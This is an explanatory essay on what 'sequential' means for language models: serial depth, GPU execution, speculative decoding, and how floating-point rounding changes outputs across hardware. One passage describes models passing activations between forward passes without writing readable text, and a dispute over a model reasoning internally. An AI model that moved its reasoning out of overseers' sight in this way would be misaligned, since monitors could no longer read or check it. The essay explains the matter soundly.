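# Do AI systems reason in a different order from the digital hardware they run on?

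## What does it mean to call a computation sequential?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. ChatGPT and Claude are the best-known products based on such programs. These models are neural networks, a kind of program loosely inspired by nerve cells, and they run on digital chips, as spreadsheets and web browsers do.

Two common descriptions of how an AI model computes seem to conflict. In one, a computer follows instructions one after another, and in the other, a neural network computes everywhere at once. The textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* draws a similar contrast between conventional computers and brains. If a model is both a neural network and a program on a computer, it is not obvious how both descriptions could be true, or which is relevant to how the model reasons. Much of the difficulty comes from the word "sequential", which people apply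 to at least four different things.

### From instructions to text

An instruction is a pattern of bits that makes a processor carry out one small operation, such as adding two numbers, copying a number from memory or jumping to another part of the program. Dive into Systems' *The Processor's Execution of Program Instructions* describes the cycle a processor repeats to run instructions. The processor keeps the memory address of the next instruction in a small store called the program counter. It fetches the instruction at that address and moves the counter on to the one that follows. If every instruction is 32 bits (four bytes) long, the counter goes up by four each time.

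Theorists use a simplified version of this machine, called the random-access machine. *Introduction to Parallel Algorithms* (Blelloch, Dhulipala and Sun, 2023) describes it as a single processor that works through a program. Every instruction takes one unit of time, so a computation's running time is the number of instructions from start to finish. This is roughly the idea behind "one after another", although no real machine behaves quite like this, and the graphics processors that run most language models carry out many operations at once.

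A neural network is a long formula. Its basic part is the unit, a small calculation that multiplies each of several numbers by a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple function. One common function keeps positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training adjusts the weights, but they stay fixed while the model is in use. A large model has billions of them. A unit's output, called its activation, depends on the input and so differs from one text to the next.

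The textbook section *Feedforward Neural Networks* writes a network as nested functions, f(x) = fₙ(… f₂(f₁(x)) …), where each function is one layer of units and n is the depth of the network. Each unit takes its inputs from the previous layer, not from other units in its own layer. A machine with enough parts could therefore compute a whole layer at the same time, but it would have to finish the first layer before it could complete any unit in the second. Running an input through all the layers once is called a forward pass.

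Nearly all large language models share one design, the transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, present as the standard one. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. At each layer, a step called attention lets the calculation at one position in the text draw on the activations at earlier positions, and a further step then works on each position separately. Both steps handle all the positions of the available text side by side. (A transformer layer is thus a short run of operations, which matters when one comes to count them.)

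The forward pass produces a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and the software uses the scores to pick one. After "The capital of France is", the token "Paris" will probably score highest. The software adds that token to the text and runs the network on the longer text to get the next one, so an answer of 200 tokens takes 200 forward passes. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) describes the whole process as one large circuit made of copies of the same network, with each copy wired to the output tokens of all the copies before it.

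Some of the tokens a model produces can be intermediate steps. If a user asks for 17 × 24, a model may write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68 before it gives 408. Researchers call this intermediate text a chain of thought. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares it to writing down one's working in a hard maths problem, because the model gets part of the way, writes down the intermediate result, and takes that result back in as input. A single forward pass can take a calculation only so far, and the written result lets the next pass continue from there.

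### Adding eight numbers

Take the numbers 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2 and 6. Most people would add them by keeping a running total, which goes 4, 8, 9, 14, 23, 25, 31. That is seven additions, and every addition after 3 + 1 has to wait for the total so far. One can also add the numbers in pairs, and then add the results in pairs:

- 3 + 1 = 4, 4 + 1 = 5, 5 + 9 = 14, 2 + 6 = 8
- 4 + 5 = 9, 14 + 8 = 22
- 9 + 22 = 31

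This also takes seven additions and gives 31, but none of the four additions on the top line depends on the result of another. The longest chain in which each addition depends on the one before includes one addition from each line, for instance 3 + 1, then 4 + 5, then 9 + 22. That chain is three additions long, compared with seven for the running total.

A computation's work is its total number of operations, and its serial depth is the length of its longest chain of dependent operations. Both methods have a work of seven, but the serial depth is seven for the running total and three for the pairs. Blelloch and Maggs define the two quantities this way in *Parallel Algorithms*, though they call the second "depth" and other authors call it "span". They also state that when n is a power of two, adding n numbers in pairs takes n − 1 additions with a depth of log₂ n. Adding 1,024 numbers this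 way therefore takes 1,023 additions, but the longest chain is only ten, and each doubling of the list lengthens it by one.

Neither quantity depends on who or what does the adding. One person needs seven turns to add the eight numbers in pairs. Two people need four turns, because the four additions in the top line take them two. Four people need three turns, and a fifth would have nothing to do. The University of Washington lecture slides *CSE 332 Data Abstractions* (2012) give the general rule that more than n/2 adders bring no further gain, since each addition uses up two numbers. Blelloch and Maggs insist on separating the parallelism in an algorithm from a particular computer's ability to do several things at once.

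Work and serial depth together still say a good deal about how long a job will take. Write W for the work, D for the serial depth, P for the number of processors and T for the running time. Then, Blelloch and colleagues show,

max(W/P, D) ≤ T ≤ O(W/P + D),

where the O means "up to a constant factor". The lower limit is easy to see, because P processors can do no more than P operations in one step, and no number of processors can shorten a chain whose links must wait for each other. For the upper limit, one takes the computation line by line, as in the list above, and divides each line among the processors. At worst, each line wastes part of one step. With a single processor the work settles the running time, and with an unlimited supply of processors the serial depth does.

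A single processor also has some choice of order. It could do the top line and then the middle line, or it could finish the left half (3 + 1, 4 + 1, 4 + 5) before starting the right, and the answer would still be 31. According to Blelloch and colleagues, every order that respects the dependencies gives the same result if the program contains no races and no other source of chance. Two instructions race if neither has to come before the other and one of them writes to a memory location that the other reads or writes.

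Serial depth is primarily a property of a method, so a long chain of steps may mean only that someone chose a poor method. Adding numbers in pairs works because additions can be grouped in any way. Other tasks seem to offer less freedom. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with Sudoku. In a batch of easy puzzles, a solver can fill many of the blanks independently. In a hard puzzle, each blank depends on others, so the solver has to work through a long chain of deductions. The batch and the hard puzzle may require the same total computation, yet extra processors speed up only the batch. The example illustrates how two jobs can involve equal work but very different serial depth, though it doesn't prove anything about Sudoku itself.

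The same counting applies to neural networks. Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a tiny one with a single input, two layers of four units and a single output:

- In the first layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and applies its function, which makes a chain of two.
- In the second, each unit multiplies four activations by weights, adds the products in pairs and applies its function. The multiplications count one, the additions two and the function one, which makes four.
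- The output multiplies and adds in the same way but applies no function, which makes three.

The network's serial depth is at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Its total work, counting every multiplication, addition and function, is 47.

In a real model, the total number of operations is far larger than the serial depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated by hand that a forward pass of the largest Gemma 3 model, a Google language model with about 27 billion weights, has a serial depth of at most 11,662 at the longest text it accepts. For each token, the model uses nearly all its weights in at least one multiplication, which takes tens of billions of operations. Longer texts add little to the depth, since the formula for this model is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens, and doubling the text therefore adds only 20. These depths are upper bounds, because a cleverer arrangement might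 do the same calculation in fewer dependent steps. The bound also depends on how the calculation is written down. The same researchers built an automatic calculator that takes the model's code as it stands, and it gives 14,856.

### Where the four senses part

When people call a language model sequential, they may mean any of the following.

- Execution order is the order in which the machine carries out its operations.
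- Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before.
- Text order is the order in which the tokens of an answer appear.
- Explicit reasoning is working that the model writes out in steps, as in a chain of thought.

Execution order and serial depth differed in the eight-number sum, where one person took seven turns to do a computation with a serial depth of three. They would also differ, on a larger scale, for a language model on a single processor. The processor would perform billions of operations one at a time, but the longest chain in which each operation needs the previous one's result would be some thousands of operations long.

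A process can also use a long chain of steps to solve problems that do not require one, as with the running total. Diffusion models, which many image generators use, start from random noise and refine it over many rounds, each of which takes the previous round's output as its input. Liu and colleagues prove that if the network inside such a model can solve only the problems that constant-depth circuits can solve, the same is true of the whole model, even with infinitely many rounds. They say a practical shortcut for running these models might exist, but they do not offer one.

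A model can also produce text in an order that the content doesn't require. If a user asks for the capitals of Japan, Peru and Kenya, an ordinary transformer produces Tokyo, then Lima, then Nairobi, although nothing about Lima depends on Tokyo. The order comes from the generation procedure, which produces one token per forward pass. Text diffusion models, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe them, produce all the tokens of a passage in parallel, then take that whole draft as input and produce another. They don't produce the words from left to right, but they do produce the drafts in sequence, and each draft depends on the previous one.

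Text in a sensible order also doesn't guarantee that the model reasoned in that order. Suppose a model answers the multiplication question with "408, because 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68". The steps are correct, but the forward pass that produced 408 ran before any of them were written, so the answer cannot have depended on the written steps. When the steps come first, the answer can depend on them, and writing them lengthens the chain of operations available to the model. Over 200 tokens, the largest Gemma 3 model could in principle run a chain of up to about 2.3 million operations, 200 times the bound for one pass.

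A model could carry out a long chain of serial steps without writing anything. Brown-Cohen and colleagues analyse proposals in which a model feeds the activations from the end of one forward pass directly into the next, with no token in between. Serial depth then grows with the number of passes, as it does with a chain of thought, but there is no text to read. A figure for depth can therefore become a public issue. In September 2026, after a press report that OpenAI's model Astra does more of its reasoning internally, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that its depth "is within a factor of two of GPT-4", as Hashim reports. His claim concerns serial depth within a single step, before the model has to write something down. It doesn't cover how much the model writes or the order in which its chips do the arithmetic.

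The two descriptions at the start concern different senses of "sequential". "A computer follows instructions one after another" is about execution order, the order in which a processor with a program counter gets through a program. It applies equally to the running total and the pairs. "A neural network computes everywhere at once" is about serial depth, which depends on which results need which others. Here "everywhere" covers only the units within one layer, since each layer needs the output of the one before it.

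## Is the hardware that runs language models sequential?

The chips that run most language models carry out thousands of operations at once, unlike a single core of an ordinary computer, which works through instructions roughly one at a time. These chips follow a strict order only for some steps, partly because the network requires it and partly because of how engineers write the software.

### Many threads, one instruction

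Even ordinary processors do not work strictly in sequence. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, point out that processors commonly start a task before confirming that the program needs it. The best-known case is branch prediction, in which the processor predicts which path the program will take and starts executing it. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards that work, and the program's result is the same as if every step had run in order.

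A graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip first built for drawing images, does much more work in parallel than an ordinary processor. Modular, a company that makes AI software, describes GPU cores as simpler than those of an ordinary processor, lacking branch prediction but good at performing the same operation on a large amount of data. In a typical AI server, an ordinary processor runs the main program and sends the heavy arithmetic to the GPU.

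It hands the work over in small programs called kernels. According to NVIDIA's *Programming Model*, launching a kernel starts many copies of it, often millions, called threads. Each thread uses its own number to select which piece of data to handle. The GPU runs threads in groups of 32, called warps, and all the threads in a warp execute the same instruction at the same time on different data. If only half the threads in a warp take a branch, the other half do nothing while that branch's instructions run.

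Suppose a program adds two lists of 1,024 numbers, entry by entry. A simple core would perform 1,024 additions one after another. A GPU could use 32 warps, each performing 32 additions with a single instruction. Each warp still executes its instructions in sequence, much like the core, but each instruction does more work and many warps are active at once.

Warps belong to larger groups called blocks, and each block runs on one section of the chip, a streaming multiprocessor. NVIDIA's current GPU, Rubin, has 224 of these multiprocessors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference*. Together they contain 896 matrix units, circuits that multiply grids of numbers and add up the products, the operation a neural network needs most. NVIDIA requires programmers to write kernels whose blocks can run in any order, in parallel or in series. A GPU with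 one multiprocessor could therefore run the blocks one at a time, while a large one runs hundreds at once.

### One kernel after another

Software usually runs a transformer layer as a series of kernels, such as one for a matrix multiplication and another for a step of attention, and the GPU runs these in order. No multiprocessor starts the next kernel until all of them have finished the current one. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ForgeMegakernel*, count 280 to 448 kernel launches for each token on an H100, an older NVIDIA GPU.

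Some of this waiting comes from the neural network's structure, since each layer needs the previous layer's output. But a multiprocessor may also wait for results that its next piece of work doesn't use. Li and colleagues therefore had AI coding agents write one large kernel for the whole step. In this "megakernel", counters record which pieces of work have finished, and each multiprocessor starts a piece as soon as that piece's inputs are ready.

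For Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion weights, using the megakernel cut the time per token by about 7%, from 6,009 to 5,601 microseconds (millionths of a second), when the GPU served a single short request. The model got 96.5% of a set of school maths problems right with the megakernel and 97.5% without it. Across the other models and settings, accuracy sometimes rose slightly and sometimes fell. Both versions ran the same network with the same dependencies, so the speedup came from removing launches and waits that the network did not need.

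### Sixteen billion operations for one token

How much work does one token involve? Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, also has about eight billion weights. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, the count *LazyWeights* (2026) uses, so a token takes about 16 billion operations. (Attention adds some more, which grows with the length of the text.)

A processor performing one billion operations a second would need 16 seconds for the token, and 53 minutes for an answer of 200 tokens. NVIDIA lists a single Rubin GPU's peak speed as four million billion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At that rate, the arithmetic for the token would take four microseconds.

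In practice it takes much longer, because the chip also has to read the weights from memory. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) lists Llama 3 8B at 16 gigabytes with 16-bit (two-byte) weights. NVIDIA says Rubin's memory delivers at most 19.2 terabytes a second, so reading all the weights once takes about 0.83 milliseconds, roughly 200 times as long as the arithmetic. At the 22 terabytes a second that Tom's Hardware reported earlier, it would still take 0.73 milliseconds.

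| One token from a model of about eight billion weights | Time |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic at one billion operations a second | 16 s |
| Arithmetic on a Rubin GPU at its peak rate | 0.004 ms |
| Reading the weights on a Rubin GPU | 0.83 ms |
| Reading the weights on an H100 | 4.8 ms |
| Whole step on an H100, as Li and colleagues measured it for Qwen3-8B | 6.0 ms |

The last two rows suggest the calculation is realistic. Li and colleagues give the H100's peak memory bandwidth as 3,350 gigabytes a second, and reading alone accounts for most of the time they measured.

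Patel and Singh express the same limit with the roofline model, in which a chip's rate of arithmetic can't exceed either its peak or the number of bytes it reads per second times the number of operations it performs on each byte. Here each two-byte weight takes part in two operations, or one per byte, so a Rubin GPU could perform at most 19.2 trillion operations a second, about half a percent of its peak. It would need about 200 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy.

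Serial depth is not the main limit either. The bound for the largest Gemma 3 model was 11,662 operations in a row. At one operation per clock cycle, an H100 running at 1.98 billion cycles a second would finish that chain in about six microseconds. Real operations take several cycles each, but even 60 microseconds would be far less than the time spent reading weights. The formula for running time in terms of work, serial depth and processors counts only operations, so it leaves out the time spent moving data, which matters most here.

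### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

A transformer processes all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, so the chip uses each weight it reads for every token. A 1,000-token prompt requires about 16 trillion operations, which take four milliseconds at Rubin's peak rate. Reading the weights once still takes less than one millisecond, so arithmetic now limits the speed.

A model generates its answer one token at a time, so the chip has to read the weights again for each token. *HyPAIC* (2026) notes that data centres with many machines commonly process prompts on some and generate answers on others, since prompts need fast arithmetic and answers need fast memory.

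The software keeps a key-value cache of the activations that attention will need from earlier tokens, so each pass processes only the newest token. This saves a lot of arithmetic, but the chip has to read the cache at every step. Patel and Singh calculate that the cache for Llama 3 8B takes up about half a gigabyte at 4,000 tokens and would reach 17.2 gigabytes at 128,000, slightly more than the model's weights.

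*Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026) found that reasoning workloads spend a larger share of their time generating tokens, where memory limits the speed. A model that writes out a long chain of thought therefore spends most of its time in the phase that makes the least use of the chip's parallel arithmetic.

### Many chips and many users

Large models do not fit on one chip. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, and a Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill seven of them. *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2023) describes a common way to divide a model. Each chip holds a slice of every layer and computes its part of the result. After each attention step, and after each step that treats positions separately, the chips must combine their parts before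 going on.

Splitting a model across chips also makes it faster, up to a point, because they all read their slices of the weights at the same time. Chen and colleagues ran Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, on 16 of Google's AI chips and generated a token every 14.1 milliseconds. A similar model with seven billion weights was fastest on four chips, at five milliseconds per token. Spreading it over 16 made it slower, because exchanging results between the extra chips took more time than they saved on reading and arithmetic.

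A single chip can also work on many answers at once. After reading a weight, it can use that weight to compute the next token for two different users, so the second user adds arithmetic but hardly any reading. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes generation as sequential within one answer and parallel across the requests in the batch. In one of the paper's tests, a system produced 845 tokens a second with ten requests and 931 with eleven, so each request still got about 85 tokens a second.

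At each step, the chip produces one token for every request in the batch, rather than finishing one user's answer before starting the next. The software can let requests join or leave the batch between steps, which engineers call continuous batching. The size of the batch can also affect how the chip rounds its sums, and occasionally which token it produces. The saving from batching is limited because each request has its own key-value cache, which the chip must read separately.

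### Speculative decoding

Batching increases the number of answers but does not shorten the time for any one of them. For that, many systems use speculative decoding, which Leviathan and colleagues at Google and Chen and colleagues at DeepMind developed independently. It relies on the fact that the large model can check several tokens in about the time it takes to generate one. Chordiya (2026), in *Lossless but Not Free*, sets out one round of the method. With four drafted tokens it goes like this:

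1. A small, fast model, the draft model, generates four tokens in the usual way, one after another.
2. The large model runs once on the text and all four drafted tokens. This gives its own probabilities at each of the four positions, and also for the token that would come after them.
3. The software goes through the drafted tokens from left to right. If the draft model gave a token the probability q and the large model gave it p, the software accepts the token with probability min(1, p/q).
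4. At the first rejection, the software discards that token and everything after it. It then draws a replacement from a new distribution, in which each token's probability is proportional to max(0, p − q). If it accepts all four tokens, it draws a fifth from the large model's probabilities for the next position.

Each round produces one to five tokens from a single pass of the large model. That pass can process the positions in parallel because the draft supplies tokens that the model would otherwise have to generate one at a time.

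It may seem that the small model must influence the answer, but the acceptance rule cancels its influence out. Suppose the text so far is "Tomorrow will be" and only three tokens are possible:

| Next token | Draft model (q) | Large model (p) | Drafted and accepted | Drawn after a rejection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sunny | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| cloudy | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
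| cold | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The draft model proposes "sunny" too often, so the software accepts it only three times out of four. Rejections make up 0.2 of all cases, and the software always replaces the rejected token with "cloudy", the only token the draft model proposes too rarely. The totals match the large model's probabilities. The same holds for any two distributions, because min(p, q) + max(0, p − q) always equals p. A poor draft model causes more rejections, which slows generation but does not change the output distribution, apart from small rounding differences.

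The output follows the large model exactly only if the last step is done correctly. *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) mentions a simpler variant, also widely used, that draws the replacement directly from the large model's probabilities. With this variant, "sunny" would come up 72% of the time in the example, so the match would no longer be exact.

Chordiya tested the exact method by generating about 9,200 tokens with it and as many with the large model alone. A statistical test detected no difference in how often each token occurred. When the software always took the most probable token, both methods produced identical text on all five test prompts. A sample of this size could miss a small error, but the proof doesn't depend on the experiment, which mainly checks that the code does what the proof assumes.

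In one example from Leviathan and colleagues, the larger model needed only nine passes to generate a sentence of 38 tokens. Chen and colleagues made Chinchilla 2 to 2.5 times as fast by adding a draft model with four billion weights. When writing computer code, Chinchilla ran faster than the hardware's memory would allow with ordinary generation, which produces one token per pass.

The method requires extra computation. Leviathan and colleagues calculate that if the draft has five tokens and the software accepts each one 80% of the time, the method produces an average of 3.69 tokens per pass. The large model also performs 1.63 times as many operations per token as it normally would, because it processes some tokens that the software then discards. The extra operations add little time on a chip whose arithmetic units are mostly idle.

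The hardware therefore need not work in the order of the text. When checking drafted tokens, the chip calculates probabilities for the fourth token alongside those for the first, and some of these calculations are for tokens that never appear in the final text. *Training Parallel Speculative Draft Models by Directly Minimizing Expected Decoding Rounds* (2026) also has the draft model propose a whole block of tokens in parallel, again without changing the output distribution. In each version, the final text keeps the dependencies of ordinary generation, because the software accepts a token only after checking it against those before it. The software does the dependent work early, based on a prediction, which Leviathan and colleagues compare to a processor's handling of a branch.

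A step meant to run in parallel can also run sequentially. On the laptop Chordiya used, one piece of software carried out the check in speculative decoding one position at a time for small batches. Partly for this reason, speculative decoding was slower than ordinary generation in three of his five setups. In the best setup, it was 1.61 times as fast.

### How parallel chips shaped the transformer

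Hardware has also influenced which networks people build. Before transformers, many language models were recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and carry activations from each token to the next. The calculation for the thousandth token can't start until the previous 999 are done. This slows training, where the whole text is available in advance and a transformer can learn from all the positions in a single pass.

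*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017), which introduced the transformer, gave this as a reason for abandoning recurrence. Patel and Singh credit the change with making training possible on a scale nobody had reached before. The change also limits what one forward pass can compute, because the number of layers is fixed.

In 2020 the computer scientist Sara Hooker used the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. One of her examples was neural networks, whose central ideas were decades old by the time GPUs made them practical. The transformer seems to fit the description at least in part, but it is hard to tell how much, because nobody has trained the alternatives at the same scale on chips that suited them equally well.

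Hardware also influences smaller design decisions. Attention in each layer runs several calculations in parallel, called heads. In Llama 2 7B every head stores its own entries in the key-value cache, while in Llama 3 8B groups of heads share them. By Patel and Singh's figures, sharing reduces the cache at 4,000 tokens from 2.1 gigabytes to about half a gigabyte. They regard this as a decision more about memory bandwidth than about modelling language.

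## What changes when the same network runs on a different machine?

A trained network's weights are a file of numbers, and anyone with the file can run the network on a large GPU or an old PC with a single processor. The two machines carry out the operations in very different orders. With exact arithmetic, they would still produce the same answer, and only the time and cost would differ. But computers round their results, and the rounding can make the same model produce different answers on different machines.

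### Two orders, one answer

A small example network has two inputs, two hidden units (units between the inputs and the output) and one output unit. The inputs are 3 and 2. Hidden unit A has weights 2 and −1, so its total is 6 − 2 = 4. Hidden unit B has weights 1 and 1, so its total is 3 + 2 = 5. Both hidden units apply a function that leaves positive totals unchanged, so their outputs are 4 and 5. The output unit has weights 3 and −2 and applies no function, so the network's output is 12 − 10 = 2.

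A machine with several processors would probably go through the network layer by layer:

1. It does the four multiplications for the hidden units, which give 6, −2, 3 and 2.
2. It adds each pair, which gives 4 and 5.
3. It applies the function to both totals, which leaves 4 and 5.
4. It does the two multiplications for the output, which give 12 and −10.
5. It adds them, which gives 2.

A single processor could instead do everything that involves A before starting on B. It would get 6, −2, 4, 4 and 12, then 3, 2, 5, 5 and −10, and finally 2. This order mixes the layers, because the processor does part of the output unit's work before it has computed B. One processor could carry out the eleven operations in 1,008 different orders without needing a result it hasn't computed yet, and every order gives a final result of 2.

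Changing the order of a network's operations doesn't change their results, as long as each operation runs after the ones that supply its inputs and the program has no races. If any results differed between two such orders, one of the orders would have a first operation whose result differed. Its inputs came from earlier operations, so they would be the same in both orders. But the same operation on the same inputs gives the same result, so there can be no such operation. This holds for billions of weights as well as for six.

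If two machines compute the same scores for the next token, and use the same random numbers if they choose tokens at random, they add the same token to the text. The next forward pass then starts from the same input on both, so if this holds at every step, they produce the same whole answer.

### Turing's universal machine

This argument assumes that both machines can carry out all the operations. Alan Turing showed in *On Computable Numbers* (1936) why this requirement is easy to meet. He described an abstract machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one at a time, and proved that one such machine, called universal, can reproduce the output of any other when given a description of it. An ordinary computer with enough memory can do the same.

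A single processor can imitate a GPU by carrying out the first step of every thread in turn, storing the results, then doing the same for the second step, and so on. It can also imitate the GPU's rounding if someone programs it to. A machine that works on one thing at a time can therefore compute anything that a parallel machine can.

The guarantee assumes unlimited time and memory, which no real computer has. It also applies to the machine, not the network. A computer that can run every program can run a network that gets every sum wrong, and moving the network to another universal computer won't correct them. Turing's result concerns only a machine's output, so it can't settle philosophical objections to digital minds.

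### What a faster machine buys

In 1974 the mathematician Richard Brent gave the upper limit on a parallel machine's running time without an unspecified constant factor. With work W and serial depth D, the time on p processors is at most

W/p + D.

For the small network above, W is 11 and D is 5, so two processors need at most 10.5 steps, though they can finish in six.

For the largest Gemma 3 model, two operations for each of 27 billion weights make about 54 billion operations per token. With 1,024 tokens of text, the formula from Brown-Cohen and colleagues puts the serial depth at no more than 11,522. Leaving aside attention's share of the work, Brent's bound gives these limits:

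| Processors | Steps per token, at most |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54 billion |
| 1,000 | 54 million |
| 1 million | 65,522 |
| 1 billion | 11,576 |

The calculation runs more than 800,000 times as fast on a million processors as on one. Using a billion processors makes it less than six times as fast again, because by then most of the time goes into the serial chain. These figures leave out the time a real chip spends moving data.

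Hardware can greatly affect how fast a network runs. The company EXO Labs bought a Windows 98 PC with a Pentium II processor and 128 megabytes of memory for £118.88. *Running Llama on Windows 98* describes how the company's engineers adapted a 700-line program that runs Llama-type models and compiled it with 26-year-old software. A toy model with 260,000 weights produced 39 tokens a second, and one with 15 million weights produced about one a second. For Llama 3.2 1B, which has a billion weights, they estimated 0.0093 tokens a second, based on running the part of the model that fits into memory and on how fast the disk can supply the rest. At that rate, one token takes almost two minutes and a 200-token answer takes about six hours.

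A player known as Sammyuri built a language model inside the game Minecraft out of 439 million blocks. According to Tom's Hardware's *Famed gamer creates working 5 million parameter ChatGPT AI model in Minecraft*, the model has about five million weights in six layers and can take in 64 tokens at a time. Sammyuri trained it on an ordinary computer, then built the circuits that run it from redstone, the game's material for electrical parts. A reply takes about two hours when special software runs the game at 40,000 times its normal speed, and would take about nine years at normal speed. The replies are often ungrammatical or off topic, but an ordinary computer running the same weights with the same rounding would produce the same replies faster.

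At the other extreme, *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second* (Willison, 2026) describes a chip that the Canadian company Taalas designed for this one model. At the speed the company reports, a 200-token answer takes 12 milliseconds. But Taalas rounds the weights to fit in only three or six bits each. The chip therefore runs a slightly different network from the one Meta released, and that alone may change its answers. Sammyuri also rounded most of the weights, to eight bits.

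A slower machine can also use more energy to produce the same amount of text, even if it draws less power. Suppose the Windows 98 PC draws 50 watts and a server with an H100 draws 1,000. At six milliseconds per token, the server takes 1.2 seconds to generate 200 tokens with a model of eight billion weights. The PC would use about 900 times as much electricity to generate the same number of tokens with a model an eighth of the size.

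A slow machine can fail a task with a deadline even if it computes the right answer. For example, a warning to brake is useless if it arrives after the crash. Deadlines also limit how much a model can write before it answers. In one minute, the H100 in this example produces about 10,000 tokens, some of which the model can use for intermediate steps, while the PC wouldn't finish its first token. Under a time limit, the same network may therefore solve a problem on one machine and not on the other, although the network itself is no more capable on the faster one.

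### When the grouping of a sum matters

Computers store most fractions with a limited number of digits and round whatever doesn't fit. Language models commonly use BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps roughly two to three significant digits. The next number after 1 that BF16 can store is about 1.0078, compared with about 1.00000012 in the 32-bit format FP32.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If a computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which BF16 rounds up to 1.0078. If it starts with 1 + 0.0016, BF16 rounds the result down to 1. Adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1. In FP32, both orders give the same result.

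A longer sum leaves more room for such differences. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, demonstrates this with a program that shuffles eight numbers whose exact total is zero and then adds them up. Over 10,000 shuffles, the program gets 102 different totals, all very close to zero.

This doesn't refute the argument about order. The result of a rounded addition still depends only on its inputs, so all 1,008 orders for the small network would agree to the last digit even with rounding. Results can differ when software changes how it groups the numbers in a sum. For example, a running total and addition in pairs have different dependencies, and only exact arithmetic guarantees the same answer from both. Software for a parallel chip often regroups long sums to keep the chip's parts busy, and the best grouping depends on the machine and its workload.

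Rounding differences are usually too small to affect the text, but they matter when two tokens are almost equally likely. In one case from Yuan and colleagues, a run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Another run of the same model on the same question gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Software that always takes the most likely token would write "know" in the first run and "have" in the second. After that, the two runs continue different texts, so later differences no longer come only from rounding.

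### Twelve ways to run one model

Yuan and colleagues measured how much this affects test scores. They tested two reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, and two ordinary chat models, all with seven or eight billion weights. They ran each model in twelve set-ups, covering every combination of two types of GPU (NVIDIA's L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. The software always chose the most likely token rather than sampling at random. They repeated the tests in BF16, FP16 (a more precise 16-bit format) and FP32.

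AIME'24, one of their five tests, consists of 30 problems from a mathematics competition. The table gives the standard deviation of each model's score over the twelve set-ups, in percentage points:

| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
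| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

(Yuan and colleagues print some of the zeros as numbers around 10⁻¹⁷, presumably rounding errors themselves.)

On a 30-problem test, 9.15 points is about 2.7 problems, so a typical set-up scored two or three problems away from the average with the same weights and questions. Answer lengths also varied, with an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens per problem. This model's twelve answers diverged on all 30 problems in BF16, after about 46 tokens on average, but never diverged in FP32.

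Reasoning models varied more, partly because they write longer answers. In these tests they could produce up to 32,768 tokens per answer, compared with 2,048 for the chat models, and each token is another chance for a near-tie. The gap between their two most likely tokens was also often very small.

The size of the test also affects how much scores vary. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same reasoning model's standard deviation in BF16 was only 1.04 points, or about five problems. More answers changed than on AIME'24, but the gains and losses largely cancelled out.

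In FP32, about 24% of this model's answers on the hardest set of programming problems still diverged somewhere, and its score had a standard deviation of 0.42 points.

### Ability or path?

Differences of several problems seem to come from imprecise arithmetic rather than from the model reasoning better on some machines. On A100s, the Qwen-based reasoning model solved 14, 14, 11, 13, 16 and 14 problems in the six BF16 set-ups, an average of 13.7. With the more precise FP32 arithmetic, it solved 13 every time, so the score became repeatable but did not improve.

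Yuan and colleagues also sampled tokens at random according to their probabilities, and averaged the scores of 64 runs in each set-up on the A100s. For the same model, the averages stayed between 53.4% and 55.6% in all three number formats. If one machine or format had damaged the model's ability, its average should have been lower. Rounding seems instead to affect which of many possible paths a single run follows through a problem, and only some of those paths lead to the right answer.

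A rough calculation supports this reading. If a model solved each of 30 problems with an independent probability of 45%, chance alone would give its score a standard deviation of about 9.1 points, close to the 9.15 points measured across the twelve set-ups. Real problems differ in difficulty, which makes the expected spread smaller, and twelve set-ups are too few to measure a spread precisely.

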